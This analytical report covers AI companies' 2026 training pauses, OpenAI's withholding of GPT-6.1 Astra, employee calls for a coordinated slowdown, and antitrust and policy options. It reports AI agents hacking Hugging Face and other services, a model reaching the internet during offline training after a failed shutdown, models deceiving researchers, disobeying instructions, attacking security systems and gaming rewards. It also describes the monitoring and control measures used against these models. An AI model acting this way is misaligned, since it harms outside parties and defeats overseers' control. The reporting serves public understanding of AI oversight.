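In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) discussed with Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Tallarita has studied unequal voting rights and companies that promise to serve more than their shareholders. Founder control is a weak answer because the commitment then lasts only as long as the founders hold to it. It offers no protection if they come to believe that winning the race is the safest course. Anthropic's founders already believe something close to this, since their business plan depends on using AI to build better AI before their rivals do.

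The trust is supposed to cover that case, but the founders also have a good deal of influence over the board. Amodei's sister Daniela chairs it and sits on its nominating committee. Nasdaq's rules normally require independent directors on that committee, but they exempt companies where a single holder controls the board, as the trust does at Anthropic.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the listing to put increasing pressure on this structure. Anthropic could strengthen it without weakening the founders' protection from the market. The trust could keep its fourth seat filled, preferably with someone who can read a safety evaluation without help. The board could remove the chief executive's casting vote on whether to release a model. Anthropic could also require a wait of a few weeks before the founders and employees can overrule the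 trust during a stop. This would give the directors time to show the staff their evidence, which OpenAI's directors never did.

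## OpenAI's pauses and withheld model, August to October 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026 OpenAI twice paused the training of its most capable models, then withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's directors had dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 because they did not trust him, but in 2026 the company acted because it thought the models were unsafe, and Altman defended its caution in public. Both pauses ended within weeks, and OpenAI kept its existing products on sale.

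### The attack on Hugging Face and the two-week pause

In July, OpenAI learned that AI agents in its internal tests had attacked Hugging Face. The agents had also hacked four services that OpenAI did not name, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes how the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. OpenAI announced this pause only after it was over, so customers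 and outside investors had no chance to object.

Before the attack, OpenAI had closely monitored only the internal work it considered riskiest. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that keeping close track of agents' activity was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. If so, the company already had suitable safeguards but had not applied them to its own research, the gap that Stix and colleagues had warned about.

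### Astra and the largest training run

Astra, another unreleased model, had no part in the attack. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. A model at the Critical level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

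Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework required a slowdown. The company could still have spent weeks arguing that the evidence was incomplete, but it acted without waiting for certainty. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research into more secure environments first.

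OpenAI said early on that it would eventually release Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The company never suggested that it might abandon the model, so staff and investors faced only a delay.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once it had new safety and security requirements in place. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical level and judged the model's safeguards good enough for release.

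Its evidence was fairly good for such a short period. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier model. About one request in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals, so OpenAI added filters and monitoring, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

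OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra in September.

### The 30-minute rule and its cost

In August OpenAI also introduced a rule for stopping dangerous activity inside the company. Automated detectors check a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning for signs of theft, destruction or unauthorised access. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem.

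If the system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The rule requires OpenAI's teams to show that a project is safe to continue, whereas at most companies someone who wants to stop a project has to show that it is dangerous. The teams also don't need to persuade an executive before pausing. The rule is similar to the staff-triggered pause that Hastings-Woodhouse proposed, except that an alert has to come first. Its weakness is that it still relies on people to carry out the pause, including researchers who may want their run to finish.

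OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. This ongoing expense will grow as OpenAI runs more agents.

The total cost of the August measures is unknown. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even the higher estimate equals less than ten hours of OpenAI's expected losses for 2026. The delay to its largest training run probably mattered much more.

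### The September incident

On 20 September one of OpenAI's research models gained limited access to the internet during a training run that should have been offline. Monitoring flagged the problem within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports the shutdown failure.

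Under the August rule, the teams should have paused the run within 30 minutes of the alert unless they could show the alert was false. If it had the highest priority, the run lasted about two hours too long. OpenAI had detected the danger much faster than it did before the Hugging Face attack, and the public record doesn't show anyone with authority resisting a stop. The failure came after detection, when a person or an automated system should have stopped the run.

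OpenAI stopped the affected run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case, the written argument that the run was safe, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI set two conditions for resuming. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap, and its testers had to attack the system again to look for other gaps.

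OpenAI announced the wider pause on Friday 25 September. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported both together, but OpenAI's incident report links the pause to the escape of 20 September. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and said it expected to pause again.

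Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. The wider pause was shorter because it began after OpenAI stopped the first run. If it started on the day of the announcement, it lasted six days. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. OpenAI also barred the models from the internet during training.

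The September conditions were more specific than those in August, which helps explain why the pause was so short. But OpenAI decided for itself that it had met the conditions. On 22 October the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research disclosed that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

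### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

On Monday 28 September, with training still paused, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's own researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour, and the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

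*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a more detailed Wall Street Journal report. In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and done things outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Persistence was therefore both its main selling point and part of the danger, because an agent that keeps trying is more likely to work around a restriction.

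Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. Good test results for one version were evidently a poor guide to the next, even though the two shared a name and presumably much of their training.

News reports disagreed on how final the decision was. Beaumont described a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model. OpenAI could put most of what it had learned into a successor either way, which makes the difference less important.

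The commercial sacrifice was also modest, because customers lost only an upgrade they had never used. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before.

| Stop | What OpenAI halted | What continued | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Customer products and other research | Better isolation and wider monitoring |
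| Hold on the largest run, until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | New safety and security requirements |
| September pause, until 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Sales of existing models | Repairs and further attacks by testers |
| Withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Release of the model | Sales of GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead |

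### Who made the decisions

OpenAI has not said who ordered any of these stops. In its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, it writes only that "we" paused or resumed work. Under its framework, the decision would normally belong to Altman or someone he appointed. Altman explained the August measures on X, writing that OpenAI had always promised to act if it felt "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained the measures to reporters, and Jain spoke for the company about GPT-6.1 Astra.

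The three posts do not mention the board or its Safety and Security Committee, and nothing public shows what part either played in the stops. OpenAI has said only that the committee is overseeing the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The committee can halt a release, so it had the power to block GPT-6 Astra in September and to order OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. It may have given that order for GPT-6.1 Astra, or it may equally have learned of the decision after the executives had made it.

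The gap in the record about the restarts is more important. Executives who pause a model voluntarily do not need a director to make them do it. A director is most useful when the executives want to resume, because by then each week of waiting hurts the business and the evidence that the model is safe comes from people who report to those executives. OpenAI could show that its committee matters by publishing whether the committee approved the restarts of 28 August and 1 October, and what evidence it saw.

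### The reactions, compared with 2023

No staff revolt like the one in November 2023 became public. Staff had little reason for one, because they kept their jobs and their chief executive, and the work stopped for weeks at most. OpenAI's own researchers had also raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra. The company published test results for Astra and a list of the work it was halting, whereas in 2023 the directors gave staff no written evidence for their accusations.

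Altman's support probably mattered most. In 2023, employees who opposed the board had a leader to follow and Microsoft ready to hire them. A researcher who disliked the August pause would have had to oppose both the board and the chief executive. The case therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if directors tried to stop a model that Altman wanted to release.

Outside investors had reasons to be impatient. The Verge's *OpenAI hit the brakes. Now what?* cites an approaching stock market listing and competition from Anthropic, Chinese rivals, and open-weight models (which anyone can download and run). But OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded, so its executives did not face daily pressure from a falling share price.

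The safeguards affected customers more than the pauses did. OpenAI warned that GPT-6 Astra's monitoring might slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) explains that a ChatGPT user could review a flagged action and continue, but a task running through a developer's own software would stop. OpenAI plans to reduce these interruptions over time. Businesses that depend on long automated tasks will press it to do so, and each adjustment could make the monitoring less strict.

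In mid-August, Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, published a 186-page report and said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if the report's safeguards were followed. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by early September the company had disclosed a temporary pause in some of its advanced training. Anthropic's pause reduced the competitive disadvantage to OpenAI of pausing. Pachocki wanted companies and countries to build tools for coordinating such slowdowns, but OpenAI had paused without waiting for an agreement.

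President Trump was less sympathetic. The day after OpenAI announced its September pause, the Associated Press quoted him as saying the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China. He was talking about national policy and did not try to make OpenAI end the pause.

### What changed before GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the new model second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). OpenAI therefore remained in the leading group despite withholding a version.

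OpenAI had changed the conditions around the models by repairing its research environment and cutting training off from the internet. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes several layers of protection. OpenAI contains models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely once staff are using them, and adds safeguards that can block dangerous actions after release.

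It is harder to tell how much the model itself had changed. OpenAI may have trained the deception and overreach out of it, or released it with some of the same tendencies and relied on monitoring to catch them. Or the executives may have decided that the same behaviour was now acceptable. Training the behaviour out would be much better than relying on monitoring, since the September shutdown failed even though the monitoring worked. An outsider would need results for both versions on the same tests to tell which of these happened. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, supported the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. But he pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that the information released by then did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

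Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warned in the same collection that training a model to do well on the test that exposed a problem may not fix the underlying problem, so he wants evidence that the improvement holds in other situations. GPT-6 Astra did extremely well on a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI then had to withhold the model's successor for unauthorised behaviour.

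OpenAI was also changing the rules it was applying. In August it began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had a good reason, which was to make the framework cover training as well as release. But a company that changes its standard after withholding one model and before releasing the next should explain whether the newly released model would have passed the old standard.

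### Whether stopping was the safer business choice

A sceptic could argue that OpenAI gave up very little, because the damage had already made it risky to continue. Its agents had attacked another company, and California was investigating. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Another serious attack while it was preparing to sell shares to the public could have harmed it far more than losing a few weeks of training. The timing of the September decisions also fits this argument. OpenAI announced that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra the day before Altman addressed its annual developer conference and Greg Brockman was due at a White House meeting on AI.

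I find this convincing for the first pause. After the attack, any competent company would have stopped running the same experiments in the same environment for commercial reasons alone. The September pause is similar, since a model had again reached the internet and the shutdown had failed.

The argument is weaker for GPT-6.1 Astra, which had attacked nobody. The only evidence against it came from OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", which is partly public relations but fits the dates of those tests. Withholding Astra is the best evidence of restraint, because the researchers found the problem before customers had the model and OpenAI gave up a launch it had planned for the following month. The recent scandal still made the decision easier, because a deceptive agent released that October would have been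 very hard to defend in court.

OpenAI has shown one small sign that it can stop a model without a scandal. In July it said it had paused access to an unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods, after monitoring revealed unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had missed. Only a limited group inside the company was using the model, so OpenAI gave up little by pausing it.

In all these cases, caution either did little harm to OpenAI's business or helped it. OpenAI's leaders deserve some credit for recognising this, because a company under competitive pressure can easily convince itself to go ahead with another launch. But they have not yet held back a valuable model for many months when no recent accident had made the danger obvious. Barez welcomed OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra but argued that such decisions should not depend only on a company's voluntary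 process. He is right, because the scandal will fade and the next warning may come when OpenAI has to answer to shareholders and has no other model to sell.

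## The 2026 call to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to help make an industry-wide slowdown possible, because they thought competition kept any one company from slowing down alone. If they are right, a single company's leaders have much less choice about stopping a dangerous model than their legal powers suggest.

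### The letter and its signatories

Mowshowitz reproduces the letter's full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, after which AI might improve faster than people can understand or control it. They say society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow the whole field. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

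The signers do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option to pause rather than a pause now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, complained that the wording was too soft. Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was deliberate and worth it, because people who disagree about the size of the danger could all sign.

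*Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list saved that evening, has 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 by 2 August. All of them signed as employees of frontier AI companies, and most worked for three of those companies. The percentages below are rough because they use staff totals from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories on 28 July | Share of staff |
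|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Senior people were more likely to sign. The signatories included Dario Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

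Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Sam Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped word it and that slowing down as models improve was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. When Amodei called for a slowdown in his September essay, Altman agreed and promised to let in outside evaluators, as Anthropic had. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Demis Hassabis said the direction was right but the details needed work.

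Agreeing cost these executives very little, since the signatories had addressed their request to the government and not to their employers.

### The doubts about unreleased models

Four months later, on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

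The people who called for a slowdown had technical reasons. Models trained with rewards get better at cheating to earn them, and the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a false account of it. One researcher expected models smarter than people to be able to "trick us successfully".

Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources, some from outside the two companies, who knew about the internal debates. Together the companies employ roughly 16,000 people, according to LinkedIn. The article is therefore good evidence of a serious argument, but not of how many people were on each side. A few employees had said similar things under their own names. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and tests its alignment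 work, put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might hold back "even when it costs us" and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That last point is a good answer to people who want companies to keep their best models internal, because staff would still use those models to build the next ones.

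### What changed among the staff after 2023

In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board brought Altman back. John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever signed it, and Pachocki had already resigned over the dismissal. All three signed the 2026 letter, although Schulman and Sutskever had by then left for other AI companies. OpenAI's staff had seen the company's models break into another company, and some had come to fear success in their own research. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, but "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

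The people who signed the 2026 call did not threaten to quit. The 3.3% of OpenAI employees who signed in July set no deadline and made no demands of the company.

The financial incentives had changed little either. Employees still own shares whose value depends on future models. If every company slows down, those shares keep most of their value, but if only their own company does, rivals may take its customers. It is therefore easier for employees to ask for a joint slowdown than to ask their employer to stop alone. A chief executive who wanted to stop a model would probably get far more staff support than OpenAI's directors did in 2023, but one who wanted to go ahead would not yet face anything like that year's revolt.

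### Why stopping alone can be a losing choice

Suppose two companies have equally good models, and each must decide whether to stop development for six months. The numbers here are invented. If both make the same choice, each earns $10 billion. If only one stops, its customers move to the other, so it earns $4 billion and its rival earns $16 billion.

Each company that continues also creates a 2% chance of an accident that would cost both companies $100 billion each in lawsuits, lost customers and new restrictions. That lowers each company's expected profit by $2 billion, or by about $4 billion if both continue.

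| Expected profit | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | A: $10 billion, B: $10 billion | A: $2 billion, B: $14 billion |
| **A continues** | A: $14 billion, B: $2 billion | A: $6 billion, B: $6 billion |

If B continues, A earns $6 billion by continuing and only $2 billion by stopping. If B stops, A earns $14 billion by continuing and $10 billion by stopping. Either way, A earns $4 billion more by continuing, and the same is true of B. So both continue and earn $6 billion each, although each would earn $10 billion if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

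A law could change the result by imposing a fine of more than $4 billion on any company that continues. With a fine of $5 billion, if B stopped, A would earn $9 billion by continuing, less than the $10 billion it could earn by stopping too. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is far too small to change the result in this example.

Verification can work without a fine, as long as each company restarts when it catches the other cheating. Suppose B secretly continues during a joint stop and A finds out after one month. B earns at the $14 billion rate for that month and at the $6 billion rate for the other five, or about $7.3 billion in total, which is less than it would have earned by keeping its word. Cheating pays only if B can hide it for more than three of the six months. Anthropic seems to have had this kind of arrangement in mind in June, when it said it expected to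 slow down or pause if other frontier developers "also did so in a verifiable manner" (quoted in Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). In his September essay, Amodei described evaluators inside the companies as the key step towards such checks.

Stopping alone also becomes the better choice if the feared harm is large enough. If the accident would cost each company $400 billion, A would expect to lose $6 billion by continuing alongside B but only $4 billion by stopping. If B stopped, A would earn $10 billion by stopping too and $8 billion by continuing. In this example, stopping is the better choice once the accident would cost each company more than $300 billion.

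The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks the real situation has passed that point. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Irving argues that the danger is so great that it is irrational for anyone to keep making frontier models more capable, so the companies are not in a prisoner's dilemma. He adds that if one company stopped, it would be easier for others to follow. Mowshowitz did not agree in August, but he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

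The calculation counts harm only to the two companies. If the same accident also cost the public $1 trillion, A would save the public an expected $20 billion by stopping, five times what it would give up. "We cannot afford to stop alone" is therefore a claim about a company's profits. Leaders whose legal duties include a public mission, as at OpenAI and Anthropic, may also count the public's $20 billion. That saving depends on whether stopping alone reduces the danger. It would if the danger was the company's own model escaping control, but might not if criminals could use the rival's model instead.

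### What a six-week delay risks

Real companies are not exactly level, so how much one loses by stopping depends on its lead. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead could release its next model six weeks late and still be first, so its customers would have nothing better to switch to. With a one-month lead, it would release about two weeks after its rival. These figures assume that a six-week pause in training delays the finished model by six weeks, which is probably too pessimistic because research continues during the pause.

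Anthropic earned $17.0 billion in the third quarter, or about $1.3 billion a week, so it would lose about $7.8 billion if it closed for six weeks. The November delay did not cost it that much, because it kept selling all its existing models. The model it had not yet begun to train could not have earned anything by January even without the delay.

Most of the cost will come later, when the new model reaches customers late. If the model would have raised sales by 20%, a six-week delay would cost Anthropic about $1.6 billion in revenue at the current rate of sales. If a rival also used the delay to win 5% of Anthropic's customers for a year, that would cost another $3.4 billion. Both percentages are guesses. The second could be zero if rivals were delayed too, or much larger than 5%, because a rival with a better model can use it to speed up its own research and extend its lead. The lost profit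 would be smaller than these revenue figures because serving customers is expensive.

### Weaknesses in the argument

The payoff table ignores the business that a reputation for safety can bring in. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Anthropic's shares fell below their $83 offering price the week before it announced its training delay, but rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Its refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude also attracted customers.

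Caution doesn't always help a company, though. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic could have released a chatbot before ChatGPT but waited because it did not want to start a race. He thought this had "real commercial consequences". OpenAI started the race anyway, reportedly because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something. Anthropic had held back without OpenAI knowing, so it took on the disadvantages of stopping alone with no chance that OpenAI would follow its example. A public announcement might have removed OpenAI's reason to hurry.

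Rivals sometimes copy a visible step. Amodei said that other companies published safety policies within months of Anthropic's first one. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman soon said OpenAI would match Amodei's promise to let evaluators into Anthropic. Anthropic also disclosed a pause in some of its training within weeks of OpenAI's August pauses. These steps were all fairly easy or short. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asking every laboratory to pause for six months. Felstead notes that none did. No company has yet tested whether rivals would follow a six-month pause.

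The race also gives companies a convenient excuse. A chief executive can say that rivals would never stop without having to prove it, and each company can believe that it is the most careful and should therefore stay in front. In June OpenAI wrote that no single company should decide the pace of AI progress. That is a fair view of who should set rules for everyone, but OpenAI can slow its own work without anyone's permission. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, responded to Altman's worries with "If only there was someone who could do something about it," implying that Altman could act himself.

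The companies used to promise more. In August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, quoting their companies' earlier pledges. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause if its safety procedures fell behind, and in 2025 Meta and OpenAI had promised to stop development under certain conditions at a critical level of risk. None of the passages he quoted made stopping depend on what rivals did. The companies were already competing when they made these pledges, so competition alone does not explain why their leaders later emphasised that nobody could stop alone. The conditions that would require them to stop had also become much more likely to be met.

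### Antitrust limits on a joint stop

American companies would take a legal risk if they tried to solve the problem by signing an agreement among themselves. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors but condemn agreements to limit output without considering any justification. Courts could treat a promise by several companies to stop developing and releasing models as an agreement to limit output.

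Safety might not be a defence even if a court did weigh the benefits. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about a catastrophic risk from AI, but a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits that states could bring even if federal officials approved.

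The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests models and triggers pauses | Moderate |
| The companies formally agree to pause together | High |

A joint pause works better with firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, but Felstead points out that these features would also prove an illegal agreement. Antitrust law therefore makes it harder for companies to solve the prisoner's dilemma by private agreement. But it gives no company a reason to keep a dangerous model running, because stopping alone involves no agreement with competitors.

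The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could reduce the uncertainty by explaining which safety agreements they would tolerate. They have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring every developer to stop at certain thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but also considers it the least likely in the near term. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, quoted by Mowshowitz, suggests a narrow exemption under the Defense Production Act, which officials threatened to use against Anthropic in February. The exemption would let companies share safety practices, pay for outside evaluations and follow a common procedure for delays.

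### The limits proposed on 30 November

On the same day, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed limits for the whole industry. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants the law to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and to let an agency extend the wait. His proposal would also let the government block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, according to passages that Lifland quotes.

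Altman and Greg Brockman made their proposal hours later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how smart AI can become relative to people, and evidence of sufficient safeguards before it passes each new threshold. Altman added that the limits could rise as people gained confidence in safety measures and became more capable themselves. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

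Downes is too harsh, because a limit that can rise still slows a company down if somebody else decides when to raise it. But the limit would do very little if each company judged its own safeguards. The proposal also mentions perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a way to track progress. Outsiders could check this number, but it might not reflect some of the danger. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, so it could make the model a much better hacker without making it any better at predicting text.

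A waiting period is easier to enforce, since an inspector mainly needs to know when training ended and who used the model afterwards. It would also apply to every American developer at once, so none would lose ground to another by obeying. Lifland likes the idea but wants a longer wait. He would also rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models at capability thresholds, which involve contested judgements about safety.

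A US law would not bind Chinese developers. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so he wants the United States to pause now and try to negotiate a deal. Amodei opposes a pause but also wants talks with China. American courts could not fine a Chinese company for breaking such a deal, so it would depend on inspections and on each side's threat to restart. IFP, a think tank, recommends that the two governments use their existing talks on AI to prepare ways of verifying compliance, which negotiators would need before either country could safely promise to stop.
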